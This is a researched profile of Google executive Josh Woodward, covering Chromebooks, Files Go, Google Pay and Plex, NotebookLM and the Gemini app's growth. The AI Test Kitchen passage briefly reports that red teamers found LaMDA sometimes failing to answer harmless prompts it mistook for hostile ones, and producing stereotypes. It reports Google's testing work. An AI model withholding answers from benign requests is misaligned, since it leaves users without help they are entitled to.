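# Josh Woodward's career at Google: from intern to head of Google Labs and the Gemini app

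## Education and early products: Chromebooks, Next Billion Users and Google Pay, 2006 to 2021

Josh Woodward is a vice president at Google. He runs Google Labs, which builds and tests the company's experimental products, now mostly AI, and since April 2025 he has also run the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant for the public. He has been at Google since 2009, and in his first twelve years there he worked on laptops built around a web browser, apps for cheap phones, and a payments app.

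For most of that time he was a product manager. A product manager decides which problem a product should solve first, what to leave out and when it is good enough to release. The job also involves getting other people to agree and guiding engineers and designers, usually without being their boss. This makes credit and blame hard to assign afterwards, since a job title shows roughly how much of a product someone was in charge of but not which decisions were theirs.

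Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, develops the Gemini language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The Gemini app, which Google called Bard until 2024, is a separate product that uses those models. Whoever runs the app decides what people can do with it but doesn't build the models. Google Labs tries out new product ideas on a small scale. In an interview with Thomas, in *Josh Woodward on Google's AI Revolution*, Woodward said Labs ideas most often succeed by moving into an existing Google product or by becoming a separate product that people will pay for.

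### Education and the 2009 internship

Woodward earned an economics degree from the University of Oklahoma in 2006, then did graduate study at Oxford on how American military and economic aid affects democracy. *Josh and Kate Woodward*, a letter to prospective students on the University of Oklahoma's website, also mentions his economics and Oxford studies, and credits Oklahoma with teaching the Woodwards to write, speak and solve problems.

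Woodward's background didn't obviously point to software, and he started at Google in 2009 as a product marketing intern. CNBC corrected its profile of him on this point, but many later summaries still say he started in product management.

Product marketing and product management overlap at Google. A Google job advert on Built In, *Product Marketing Manager, Chrome Enterprise, Platforms and Ecosystems*, lists duties that include naming and positioning products, studying competitors, communicating with the outside world and helping to rank features, so marketers have some say in product decisions. But deciding what a product should be is mostly the product manager's job, while the marketer mostly works out how to present it. Woodward moved from marketing to product management at some point in the next five years, and by September 2014 he was signing company announcements as a product manager.

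### Chromebooks

A Chromebook is a laptop that runs ChromeOS, an operating system that Google built around its Chrome browser. The first models offered almost nothing besides the browser, so people opened websites instead of installing programs. Brooks (2011), in *When ChromeOS Arrives, Will Offline Support Arrive With It?*, covered the May 2011 announcement of the first two machines, from Samsung and Acer. As the title suggests, the obvious worry was whether a "nothing but the Web" computer would work offline. In return, buyers got a computer that needed very little upkeep. Taylor and Reid (2016), in *The Google Play store, coming to a Chromebook near you*, list a start-up time of seconds, built-in virus protection and automatic updates.

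Google's official biographies differ on how much Woodward contributed to this work. The current one, *Josh Woodward*, credits him with helping to "create Chromebooks". For its 2022 developer conference, Google wrote more narrowly that he had "helped lead the early Chromebook and Next Billion Users teams".

The 2022 wording fits the dates better. Developer builds of ChromeOS had existed for nearly two years when Brooks wrote in May 2011, so the first appeared in 2009, the year Woodward arrived as a marketing intern. Other people had clearly started the project before he could have had much say in it. "Helping to create" is probably best read as including work on the early machines.

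The earliest dated record of Woodward's own Chromebook work is from 11 September 2014, three years after the first models. That day, Mixter and Woodward (2014) announced in *First set of Android apps coming to a Chromebook near you* that Chromebooks could now run four apps made for Android, Google's operating system for phones: Duolingo for learning languages, Evernote for notes, Sight Words for children learning to read, and Vine for short videos. Ken Mixter signed as software engineer and Woodward as product manager.

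There were only four apps because of how the software worked. Claburn (2014) explained in *Chromebooks Now Can Run Android Apps* that Google's new App Runtime for Chrome ran Android apps using Native Client, a technology already in Chrome. Native Client let ordinary program code run inside the browser in a sandbox, which kept the code from interfering with the rest of the machine. Developers didn't have to rewrite their apps, though an app designed for fingers on a small screen might need some adjusting for a keyboard.

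Developers couldn't convert and publish their apps by themselves, however. Google chose the apps, partly from users' requests, and for the time being considered only free ones. Claburn guessed that Google excluded paid apps because they would have given publishers a reason to steer customers away from Google Play, the Android store. Developers kept 95% of revenue in the Chrome Web Store, compared with 70% in Google Play. Some web developers worried that Google was so busy with Android code that it would let the open web fall behind.

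Google went much further in May 2016, when it announced that the whole Google Play store would come to Chromebooks. Taylor and Reid, two ChromeOS engineers, signed the announcement, and Woodward's name isn't on it. By then Chromebooks had found their market in schools. According to Google's *Android apps, coming to a Chromebook near you*, American schools bought more Chromebooks in 2015 than all other devices combined, and Taylor and Reid reported that Chromebooks overtook Macs in US shipments in the first quarter of 2016. Woodward was on the team for some of this success, but the only part that carries his signature is the 2014 project, a limited first attempt at something Google later did more fully.

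### Next Billion Users

Caesar Sengupta, who has given his own account of recruiting Woodward, is the link between Woodward's work on Chromebooks and his next job. Sengupta led product work on ChromeOS from 2009 to 2015, then took charge of a new effort called Next Billion Users, and added payments three years later, according to 9to5Google's *Longtime Google VP in charge of Pay, Next Billion Users*. Woodward worked in the same three areas, in the same order, up to 2021.

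Next Billion Users, or NBU, built products for people who were just coming online, mostly on cheap phones and expensive mobile connections. Its main countries were India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Google's current biography again goes further than the 2022 version. It credits Woodward with "helping to co-found" the effort, while the earlier one says he helped lead the early team. AFP's *Google data-saving tool aims to help manage smartphone bills* (2017) credited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with forming the unit. When Sengupta left in 2021, PYMNTS's *Google Pay Exec Caesar Sengupta Plans April Exit* included a statement in which a Google spokesperson named him as a key figure in starting it. These reports don't rule Woodward out as an early member, but they suggest that "co-found" is generous, or at least that he was one of several founders.

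Woodward was a group product manager at Next Billion Users in 2017, according to *Google's New App Helps Phone Users in Emerging Markets Monitor Their Data*, a Reuters story published by Fortune. People at that grade usually oversee other product managers. The story was about Datally, an app that showed people how much mobile data each of their other apps was using and let them block the ones that used too much. Woodward told AFP that "data is like money to them" and that on its travels the team kept finding smartphones in airplane mode because their owners were afraid of background data use.

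Google tested Datally with half a million people in the Philippines, and Woodward said they cut their data use by about 30%. This is Google's own figure, and AFP reported it without a comparison group. App makers, including some at Google, were less happy at first because Datally could block their apps from using data. Woodward told Reuters that they changed their minds when they saw that users were glad to use data on apps they liked once they could see where it was going.

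Datally lasted two years. In October 2019 it lost its most useful functions on some versions of Android, and Android Authority's *Google boots mobile data saving app Datally from Play Store* (2019) reported its withdrawal the same month. Google noted on its help page, *Some data usage reporting is going away*, that Android had included its own data-saving features since version 7. Reuters had noted on launch day that some of Datally's functions were already available in the phone's settings.

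Files Go did much better, and it shows what NBU was trying to do. When the app came out on 5 December 2017, many phones in these countries had as little as 4 GB of storage (Sengupta, 2017, *Ready, set… Files Go!*). Photos, videos and forwarded jokes fill that quickly, and a full phone slows down and begins to crash. Files Go suggested deleting apps the owner never opened, duplicates, very large files, and low-resolution videos and memes, which it picked out with Google's image recognition. In a month of testing, the average user freed 1 GB, a quarter of the storage on a 4 GB phone.

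The app's other main function was sharing files without the internet. Two people near each other could send encrypted files directly between their phones at up to 125 megabits per second. At top speed, a 100-megabyte video took six to seven seconds to send and used no mobile data, which helped people who had to watch their data use.

When the product added Odia to its ten other Indian languages, Woodward spoke for it in India. He told Gadgets 360, which misspelled his name, that people with 4 GB phones were "constantly having to choose between what to keep or delete", and repeated the 1 GB figure for the average Indian user. At Google's developer conference in May 2018, he was one of four speakers in a session on Datally, Files Go and Tez, a payments app that Google had made for India. The session listing, Google's *Challenges and learnings of building for the next billion users* (2018),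 describes the speakers as engineering, product and design leads from the three apps.

Within a year of its release, Files Go had over 30 million monthly users. Pereira (2018), who led user experience at NBU, gave that figure in *Files by Google* while announcing a redesign and a new name, Files by Google. Pereira also reported that people with good phones and fast connections were using the app, which the team hadn't planned for, and wrote that products designed for the next billion users often work just as well for everyone. The app later became the file manager for Android devices in general. Google's next attempt to bring an NBU product to a rich country was much more ambitious, and Woodward had a bigger job in it.

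### Google Pay and Plex

By November 2020 Woodward was director of product management for Google Pay in the United States (Hackett, 2020, *Google revamps Google Pay app, adds 11 bank partners*). Google had created the app in January 2018 by combining Google Wallet, which people used to send each other money, with Android Pay, which they used to pay in shops by holding a phone to the terminal. The app was essentially a place to keep cards. Sengupta, who by then led payments as well as NBU, wanted something closer to what Google had in India. The American rebuild took two years and drew on Tez.

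The new Google Pay app came out on 18 November 2020. It showed people and businesses instead of the old app's stack of cards, and tapping one opened a thread of past payments that looked much like a chat. Friends could form a group to split a bill, and the app worked out who owed what. In PYMNTS's *Google Pay Redesign Heralds Rise Of Plex, Google's Smart DDA*, Woodward described the aims as helping users pay friends and businesses, find offers, and get some insight into their spending.

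That last part relied on search, which Google is good at. When Woodward demonstrated the app for Hackett, he typed "Mexican food from last week" and got his payments at a taco place. He also searched for "shirt" and found receipts containing that word in his Gmail and photos.

In *Google Pay reimagined*, Sengupta (2020) promised that Google Pay would never sell data to third parties or share people's transaction history with the rest of Google for targeting ads. Using that history to personalise the app itself was off by default. Users could turn it on for a three-month trial, which Woodward compared to a snooze button, and then the app would ask them for a decision. Hackett noted that anyone who uses a shop's loyalty scheme still gives data to the shop. In a note dated November 2025, since added to the top of Sengupta's post, Google describes new ways for users to let it use purchase information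 to personalise their experience across Google, including ads. This is also optional, but it differs from the arrangement at launch.

The boldest part of the plan was Plex, which was to be a bank account inside Google Pay with no monthly fees, overdraft charges or minimum balance. Starting in 2021, eleven banks and credit unions would hold the money, and customers would view and use it through Google's app. People could immediately join a waiting list for accounts from Citi and Stanford Federal Credit Union.

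In March 2021 Sengupta announced that he was leaving, with 30 April as his last day. His farewell letter told the team that growth had been "strong especially with younger and more mobile users". Woodward stayed for at least a little longer. On 11 May he spoke for Google in BusinessLive's *Google Pay partners up to expand its global money transfers* (2021), about a new service for sending money from the United States to India and Singapore through the transfer firms Wise and Western Union. He told PYMNTS that the idea came from users in India and the US, and that a request that looked simple was "actually incredibly complicated to pull off". Google did not want to become a remittance company, so it left the transfers, fraud checks and regulatory work to its partners, much as Plex left the banking to the banks. Building the Wise service took four intensive months, and according to American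 Banker's *Inside Google and Wise's cross-border payments push*, one of the hardest parts was giving people an obvious way to start a payment abroad.

In August, Business Insider reported that about a dozen vice presidents, directors and other employees had followed Sengupta out of the payments team. Two former employees told it that the product hadn't grown at the rate they wanted. 9to5Google relayed the report in *New Google Pay app seeing slower-than-expected growth, unclear if Plex impacted*. Google disputed the departures, attributing them to the usual turnover after a reorganisation that had merged the team with its shopping business. It would no longer promise Plex for 2021.

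Sengupta's letter and the former employees' accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since an app can grow well and still miss an ambitious target. But he was saying goodbye to his own team, and neither side gave figures for the American app. The 150 million monthly users Google quoted at the launch were spread over 30 countries.

On 1 October 2021 Google cancelled Plex. Bloomberg's *Google Shelves Plans for Bank Accounts in Revamped Pay App* (2021) cited a source who said that the project was already behind schedule when Bill Ready, a former PayPal executive, took over from Sengupta in April, and that Ready chose to drop it. Ready was concerned that other banks would see Google as a competitor, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in 9to5Google's *Google Pay abandons plans for 'Plex' bank accounts*.

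Plex doesn't seem to have ended for lack of interest. Citi said that the waiting list had passed 400,000 names and was growing by more than 10,000 a week. The average over the 45 weeks since the launch was about 9,000 a week, so sign-ups hadn't slowed. Joining the list was free, though, so its length is weak evidence of how many people would have moved their salary to Plex. The end seems to have surprised at least one partner, BM Technologies, which was to offer one of the accounts and had said earlier that week that Plex would arrive soon.

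Google closed the American app on 4 June 2024, less than three years after Plex ended. It sent users to Google Wallet, which by then held their cards for paying in shops and which Americans used five times as much. The US app's service for sending money to friends ended the same day. Google's *Simplifying our payment apps in the U.S* said that nothing would change for the millions who used the Google Pay app in India and Singapore. The app therefore survived in India, the country it was first designed for, but not in the US, where Woodward had been in charge of it. Pereira's hopeful remark about NBU products working for everyone had held true for a file manager, but payments proved harder. Nobody has shown whether the Indian design was the problem or whether Americans already had enough ways to pay.

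Nobody has publicly blamed Woodward for the result either. His name doesn't appear in Bloomberg's story or in 9to5Google's accounts of the slow growth and the cancellation. It was Sengupta's project, and Ready decided to stop it. As director of product management, Woodward must have had a real part in the redesigned app's design and features, but the sources don't separate his choices from Sengupta's.

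Google's 2022 and current biographies of Woodward both omit his job on Google Pay. The omission may mean nothing, since both texts are very short, but they do mention the other two products. A 2026 summary of his career, on the page for Dinis Guarda YouTube Podcast Series' *Josh Woodward*, includes Google Pay.

No public source shows what Woodward worked on for the rest of 2021 after the money-transfer launch in May, so it isn't clear whether he was still on Google Pay when Ready dropped Plex. He next appears in the 2022 conference biography, as a senior director of product management in Google Labs.

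## Google Labs: AI Test Kitchen and NotebookLM, 2022 to 2025

By May 2022 Woodward was working at Google Labs, a revival of an earlier Labs that "went dormant for a while", as he put it in Sequoia Capital's *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*. Clay Bavor restarted it in about 2022. Bavor had been at Google since 2005. He led product and design work on Gmail, Drive and Docs, then virtual and augmented reality projects, according to 9to5Google's *Google AR head Clay Bavor leaving the company after 18 years*. In the Sequoia interview Woodward talks about working with Bavor but doesn't say how he came to work at Labs.

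Bavor left in early 2023. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, took over emerging technology projects, Fortune (2023) reported. Woodward's speaker page for Google's developer conference in May 2023 lists him as a senior director of product management, not yet a vice president.

The exact date of Woodward's promotion isn't public. Interviewing him in late 2025, soon after the release of Gemini 3, Thomas recalled that Woodward had been vice president of Google Labs when they worked together "two years ago". If that is accurate, the promotion came between May 2023 and roughly the end of that year. But the phrase may be imprecise, and the first firmly dated use of the title in this report is from March 2025, when Sequoia Capital introduced him with it. He may also have been running Labs before his title changed.

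### AI Test Kitchen

Woodward's first public project at Labs was AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google didn't yet trust enough to release widely. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, according to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*.

Google announced the AI Test Kitchen app in May 2022. Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model* (2022) reported that Sundar Pichai promised to open it up over several months while collecting feedback from AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts. The first people outside Google got access on 25 August. Woodward and Tris Warkentin, a product manager at Google Research, wrote in a blog post that the app would "gradually roll out to small groups of users in the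 U.S.", SiliconANGLE (2022) reported. Android users got access first, and iPhone users followed a few weeks later.

People who got in couldn't simply chat with LaMDA. They had three demos to choose from, which Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* quoted from the post:

- In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to explore it in the imagination.
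- In "List It", the user gave a goal or topic and LaMDA broke it down into smaller tasks.
- In "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)", the user could have an open-ended conversation, but only about dogs.

Google used the dog demo to test whether LaMDA could stay on one subject while the user tried to change it, because a language model will follow a user onto almost any subject.

In October Google published a version of the post for New Zealand, signed by Grace Chung, the head of Google Research Australia. According to the post, Google had tested LaMDA internally for a year before bringing in "red team" members, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They found the model sometimes failed to respond when certain terms came up, because it had trouble telling harmless prompts from hostile ones. It could also produce stereotypes about people's gender or cultural background, learned from its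 training data.

Google added filters that caught words and phrases that broke its rules on sexual, hateful, violent or illegal content and on personal information. Other techniques kept conversations on topic. Google acknowledged in the post that these protections had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

Finally, users could give feedback by rating each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google kept the ratings separate from users' accounts. The labels were simple enough that people might use them, but they probably worked better for catching rudeness than mistakes, since a user had to know the right answer to mark a reply as untrue.

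OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months after the first outsiders got into AI Test Kitchen. Anyone could sign up for ChatGPT and ask it about almost anything. By May 2023, Google was taking sign-ups for a range of AI experiments under the Labs name. One put AI-written overviews into Google Search, and others helped people write in Gmail and Docs, turned descriptions into music, or answered questions about a user's notes. Nine months earlier, Google had let a few people talk to a model about dogs. Now it was testing far more at once, including inside its main products, though it still limited places and released the experiments gradually.

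People could also use AI Test Kitchen to try the music tool MusicLM, which 9to5Google's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen adds ‘MusicLM’ text-to-music creator* (2023) covered that month. The app had a more lasting effect through Raiza Martin, who led it.

### From Project Tailwind to NotebookLM

Martin, a product manager who had worked on ads and payments at Google, reported to Woodward. In October 2022 Woodward asked Martin to think about what Labs could build that was "not just demos of the technology", Martin recalled in Latent Space's *How NotebookLM Was Made*. An engineer named Adam, who sat at the next desk, was working on a project called Talk to Small Corpus. The idea was to let people use a language model to question a corpus, or body of text, made up of their own documents.

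Martin had worked full time while in college, and immediately thought how useful it would have been to talk to a textbook when tired after work. Martin showed prototypes to college students, especially older ones, who understood them without explanation.

Steven Johnson, who writes books on innovation and the history of ideas, was also involved by then. He had spent decades looking for the perfect software for research and writing. Bavor and Woodward had both read his books and subscribed to his newsletter. In Google's *NotebookLM elevates your understanding of anything*, Johnson said that Bavor first thought of inviting him to give a talk, but Woodward suggested hiring him to build something instead. They contacted him unexpectedly in the summer of 2022, and he started part-time as a visiting scholar. Google had no such job, so Woodward had to work with human resources to create one.

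It's hard to say who invented NotebookLM. CNBC's profile of Woodward first named Martin as the sole originator and was later corrected. Woodward has called Johnson a co-founder, while Martin's account starts with Adam's project. Google's own history, *The inside story of building NotebookLM* (Gartenberg, 2025), dates the idea to a small team in mid-2022 and quotes Johnson as saying that four or five people, working part-time, built the first prototype in six weeks. These accounts are broadly compatible if several people were working on closely related ideas. Woodward's known role was as a manager. He helped bring in Johnson and pushed Martin towards a product people could use.

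Adam also came up with the first public name, Project Tailwind, because the software was supposed to make writing feel like having the wind at your back. Google showed the software at its developer conference in May 2023, where Woodward was a keynote speaker. It could then handle about ten documents, summarise them, list their main topics and answer typed questions.

On 12 July Google opened the product to a small group of Americans and renamed it NotebookLM, with "LM" standing for language model. *Introducing NotebookLM* (Martin and Johnson, 2023) described "source-grounding" as the main difference from an ordinary chatbot. NotebookLM answered from documents the user had chosen, which at first had to be Google Docs, while a chatbot answers mostly from its training data.

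Martin told Latent Space that the early version was basically retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, the software searches the documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives the passages and the question to the language model, which writes an answer based on the passages. The search step mattered because models at the time could take in only a few thousand words at once, too few to fit a textbook.

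Each answer cited the most relevant quotations from the documents so the user could check it. Martin and Johnson wrote that grounding answers in the documents "does seem to reduce" the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact, but they still told people to check answers against the originals. A model can misread a passage, and a correctly cited document can itself be wrong.

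For a while, the models weren't good enough to make the idea work. Johnson remembers that after the arrival of Gemini 1.5, which could take in far more text, Simon Tokumine, a director of product management at Labs, came up to him in a Google kitchen and said that "Notebook finally works". By then the tool had been open to everyone in the US since December 2023, when *NotebookLM adds more than a dozen new features* (Johnson and Martin, 2023) announced the wider release.

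The team also set up a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to talk to users directly. Discord belongs to another company, and the choice caused some argument inside Google. The server seems to have been useful. By October 2024 it had 65,000 members, and Martin said its members often noticed NotebookLM outages before Google's own monitoring detected them. Early requests from users led to saved notes, suggested questions and citations within the text of an answer.

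The team also removed features. One let people highlight a passage in a source and have the model transform it. Hardly anyone used it and it was difficult to maintain, so the team switched it off for half the users to see if anyone complained. Nobody had complained by the time Martin told the story.

### The audio feature

Audio Overviews, which turn a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two AI voices, made NotebookLM famous. Tokumine had been looking for ways to present information other than a chatbot, and this prototype survived after many others failed. Usama Bin Shafqat, an engineer who worked on it, told Latent Space that the team built the demo separately from NotebookLM, before anyone decided where it should go.

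One of the two hosts more or less stands in for the listener and asks questions, while the other explains. Each host's lines prompt the next reply, so the user doesn't have to think of questions. The hosts also say "um", pause and interrupt each other. The voice model adds these hesitations, which aren't in the written script. Johnson said some users asked for fewer of them, but he thinks nobody wants to listen to two robots talking to each other. Tokumine said ordinary text-to-speech runs ahead of the listener, and the pauses give people time to catch up.

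Woodward demonstrated the feature on stage in May 2024 with a conversation about physics, and Google released it that September. At first, users could only add their documents and press a button. In April 2025, the team made it available in more than 80 languages, after originally planning to add four. According to Gartenberg, the number of audio conversations people created each day doubled within two weeks, and the total number of NotebookLM users doubled a few weeks later when the mobile app came out. Google didn't give the starting numbers, so these figures don't show how many people were using the tool.

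On 16 July 2026, Woodward announced in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) that the product was taking the Gemini name and had more than 30 million users and 600,000 organisations. PPC Land (2026) noted that Google had counted just over 80,000 organisations in October 2024, when it stopped calling the product experimental. Google didn't say how often someone had to use the product to count as a user.

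Gemini Notebook is still a separate product, Google told business customers in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026), but people can now also open and edit their notebooks in the Gemini app. Since June 2026, Gemini Notebook has been able to write and run code in a secure cloud computer, initially for people on the more expensive plans. This lets it do calculations with the data in a spreadsheet, while the original tool could only describe its contents. In November it became able to turn a user's sources into interactive websites, such as dashboards and project trackers, according to Aranguren's *Transform notes, research, and sources into interactive sites with Gemini Notebook* (2026).

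### How Labs works

Woodward told Sequoia Capital that Labs aims to get an idea into users' hands in 50 to 100 days. Project Mariner, an experimental tool that controls a web browser on the user's behalf, took 84 days. *The Google VP on Gemini and NotebookLM Reveals All* (Yang, 2025) gives 86 days for Flow TV, a video project. NotebookLM, the best-known success, took much longer. Its makers were showing people a prototype in October 2022, and the first users outside Google got it nine months later. Martin told Latent Space, "I wish we would have launched sooner because I wanted to learn faster."

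Woodward told Sequoia Capital that the teams often have four or five people, and elsewhere he has said five to seven. Management picks broad areas that matter to Google, such as the future of software development, and the teams look for problems people actually have in those areas. Woodward, who grew up fishing in Oklahoma, compares picking an area to choosing the right pond. Teams try to reach their first 10,000 weekly users instead of planning several quarters ahead. He admits that number would be too small to show up on some other Google dashboards.

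Before that point, he tells his product managers to ignore the dashboards and watch people's eyes when they try the product. That makes sense when a product has a few hundred users and the statistics are mostly noise. But it relies heavily on the observer's judgement, and people are often polite about a demo.

Labs has a system called "block" for removing internal obstacles that are holding up a team. Woodward dealt with a similar obstacle himself when he created a job for Johnson. Labs has since used the visiting-expert arrangement for musicians, and in March 2025 Woodward was looking for a way to bring in a filmmaker.

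He also builds for models that don't exist yet. He told Sequoia Capital that making an eight-second video with Google's Veo 2 model was "obscenely expensive", but that he expected costs to drop so far that people would make five at a time without thinking about it. He advised building products that improve as models get smarter, cheaper and faster. Much of NotebookLM's improvement, for example, had come with Gemini 1.5.

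Woodward told Sequoia Capital that Labs began as a traditional incubator that built products and passed them to other parts of Google, but that by 2025 it was more interested in turning them into businesses. A project that turned photographs of a shoe into a rotating 3D image went into Google Search. Google DeepMind took over Labs' AI Studio, where developers try out Gemini models, and its Gemini API, which lets them build the models into their own software. By October 2025, AI Studio was back under Woodward.

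NotebookLM was supposed to take the other route. In March 2025 Woodward said it would stay in Labs for the foreseeable future, because it was a new kind of product that only AI made possible. Sixteen months later, Google had renamed it Gemini Notebook and added it to the Gemini app. The Next Web's *Google renames NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which Google brings experiments under the Gemini brand once they succeed. At least for NotebookLM, which had seemed the product most likely to stand on its own, the two routes were less separate than Woodward's description suggests.

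Labs also counts stopping a project early as a good result. Woodward said many of its projects won't work, "because if they're all working, you're not swinging big enough". Its failures are harder to identify than its successes. Kaya, a shopping platform for online creators that Bin Shafqat worked on, launched only briefly, but it belonged to Area 120, an older Google incubator that later became Labs. Tokumine mentioned his failed prototypes without describing them. Without a list of the projects Labs has stopped, people outside Google can't tell how often its method succeeds, and NotebookLM's success may be an exception.

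## Running the Gemini app since April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Google put Woodward in charge of the Gemini app, replacing Sissie Hsiao, and he kept Google Labs. Albergotti (2025) broke the story for Semafor, a news site, in *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*. The article quoted a memo in which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told staff the change would "sharpen our focus on the next evolution of the Gemini app". A Google spokesperson confirmed the appointment in Reuters' *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down* (2025).

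Hassabis didn't explain much in that sentence. Albergotti thought Hassabis wanted someone who could turn Google's research into easy-to-use products, and NotebookLM was good evidence that Woodward could.

Hsiao had been at Google since 2006 and had run its voice assistant since 2021. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Google gave her a hundred days to build Bard, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets new boss as it enters ‘chapter 2’* (2025). Critics attacked Bard at its launch for its made-up answers. Later its image tool embarrassed Google by drawing women and people of colour when users asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope. In her own memo, Hsiao called this period "chapter 1" and said she was optimistic about handing "chapter 2" to Woodward. She planned to take a short break and then start another job at Google.

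When Woodward took over the Gemini app, Google had very good models, but the app was much less popular than ChatGPT. A week earlier, Gemini 2.5 had reached the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes on models' answers. The app's website got roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's traffic, according to Similarweb figures that McKay reported in *Josh Woodward, Head of Google Labs, Takes Charge of Gemini App*. Web traffic leaves out people who use the phone app, and Gemini already had 350 million monthly users in March 2025.

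He told Thomas that he set aside time in his first week to learn from the team, partners, people who loved the app and people who had stopped using it.

### Who builds what

Woodward's teams handle the app's design, functions and connections to other services, while Google DeepMind's researchers develop the models. The two groups have been in the same division since October 2024, when Sundar Pichai moved the app team to Google DeepMind from the division that runs Search and Maps. He said this would get new models into the app faster and make "post-training" more efficient. Post-training is the later stage of building a model, when developers adjust how it behaves, and the app's hundreds of millions of users give them plenty of evidence about where its answers fall short.

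In March 2025, the month before Woodward took over the Gemini app, the app division gained the product team for Project Astra, an experimental assistant that can respond to what is in a camera's view. Google also hired a vice president of product for the app from Meta that month. Some of the app's later work was therefore already under way when Woodward arrived.

Woodward's job doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. Yang introduced him in October 2025 as vice president of Gemini, Google Labs and AI Studio, and SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* listed the same three responsibilities in August 2026. His biography on Google's website leaves out AI Studio.

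Woodward's superiors changed on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee model development, research, and the app and developer teams. Both mentioned "Josh" alongside Kavukcuoglu as one of the leaders Hassabis would continue to advise. Woodward presumably reports to Kavukcuoglu for the app, though neither memo explicitly states this or mentions Google Labs.

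### Nano Banana

Albergotti found it odd that OpenAI got more attention than Google in the week Gemini 2.5 came out. Google arguably had the best model in the world, but people were sharing OpenAI's new image generator all over social media. Five months later, Google had its own image tool that drew similar attention.

Google released the image model that became known as Nano Banana in the Gemini app on 26 August 2025. The app had been able to edit images since April, but, as is common with image models, it could easily change a face slightly when redrawing a photograph, and people notice tiny errors in a face they know. Google's *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* described such a picture as "close but not quite the same". Nano Banana was much better at keeping a person or a pet recognisable from one picture to the next. Google's examples were giving yourself a 1960s beehive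 haircut and putting a tutu on a chihuahua.

Android Authority's *The latest Gemini app update fixes the AI images* (2025) listed the update's other functions. Users could change someone's clothes or surroundings, blend several photos into one, apply the style of one picture to an object in another, and keep editing the result step by step. They made these edits by typing requests, so they didn't need to know photo-editing software.

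People made 5 billion images with it, and the Gemini app reached first place in Apple's App Store. The demand also strained Google's chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and runs them in its own data centres. Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, pointed out that this gives Google more control than OpenAI has and means it doesn't necessarily have to pay suppliers. A smaller company might have had a harder time keeping such a popular product running.

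The App Store chart mainly reflects recent downloads, so first place is less impressive than it sounds. Even after Nano Banana, ChatGPT was ahead in October 2025, with 93 million monthly downloads to Gemini's 73 million, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited by Bergen and Purnell.

But the interest lasted. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reported that Gemini was generating more than 150 million images a day, enough to produce another 5 billion in about 33 days. When Google added a video tool called Gemini Omni in May 2026, it described the tool to users as "like Nano Banana for videos". Nano Banana Pro, a later version of the image tool, also drew criticism.

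### User numbers

Google has announced the app's monthly users often enough to show its growth. Pichai gave the May 2025 and May 2026 figures in his speech at the company's developer conference, published as Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). The October and February figures below come from SiliconANGLE, and the early August figure comes from Pichai and Hassabis. The last is from Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

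| Date | Monthly users |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 350 million |
| May 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 750 million |
| May 2026 | over 900 million |
| 5 August 2026 | over 950 million |
| 11 August 2026 | over 1 billion |

The figures are round and mostly dated by when they were announced, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the app gained about 250 million users between May and October 2025, or nearly 50 million a month. That fits the idea that Nano Banana was a turning point, although some of the increase must have come before its release at the end of August. The app then added about 150 million more between February and May 2026, at a similar rate, without a comparable craze. Nano Banana probably brought in many people quickly, but it can't explain most of the growth since.

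Reports often set these monthly figures beside ChatGPT's, which OpenAI counts by the week. Bergen and Purnell, for example, gave 650 million monthly users for Gemini and 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, but the two can't be compared directly. If 100 people each open an app on one day a month, spread evenly, the app has 100 monthly users but only about 23 in a typical week. If they all open it every day, it has 100 weekly users too. Gemini's 650 million monthly users could therefore have meant between about 150 million and 650 million weekly users, depending on how often people used the app.

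Anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week has also used it that month, so it had at least 800 million monthly users in autumn 2025. That put it ahead of Gemini, though it's impossible to tell by how much. Because ChatGPT's monthly total could already have been above a billion, Gemini's billion monthly users in August 2026 don't show that it had overtaken even ChatGPT's 2025 figure.

### How much of this was Woodward?

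Woodward's colleagues praise him warmly in CNBC's profile. When the app reached a billion users, Pichai offered "Kudos to @JoshWoodward & the entire Gemini team" in a post that iPhone in Canada's *Google Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026) reproduced. This praise is decent evidence that people at Google think he has done the job well, although people rarely criticise a rising executive in a friendly profile. It provides little evidence of how the app would have done under someone else.

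The main disagreement is over whether better products or better models brought Google back. Albergotti thought in April 2025 that the software around a model had become as important as the model itself, which would make Woodward's job central. *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports nearly the opposite view from someone at a rival laboratory, who thought Google succeeded by making its technology world-class "above all else" and treating its uses as secondary.

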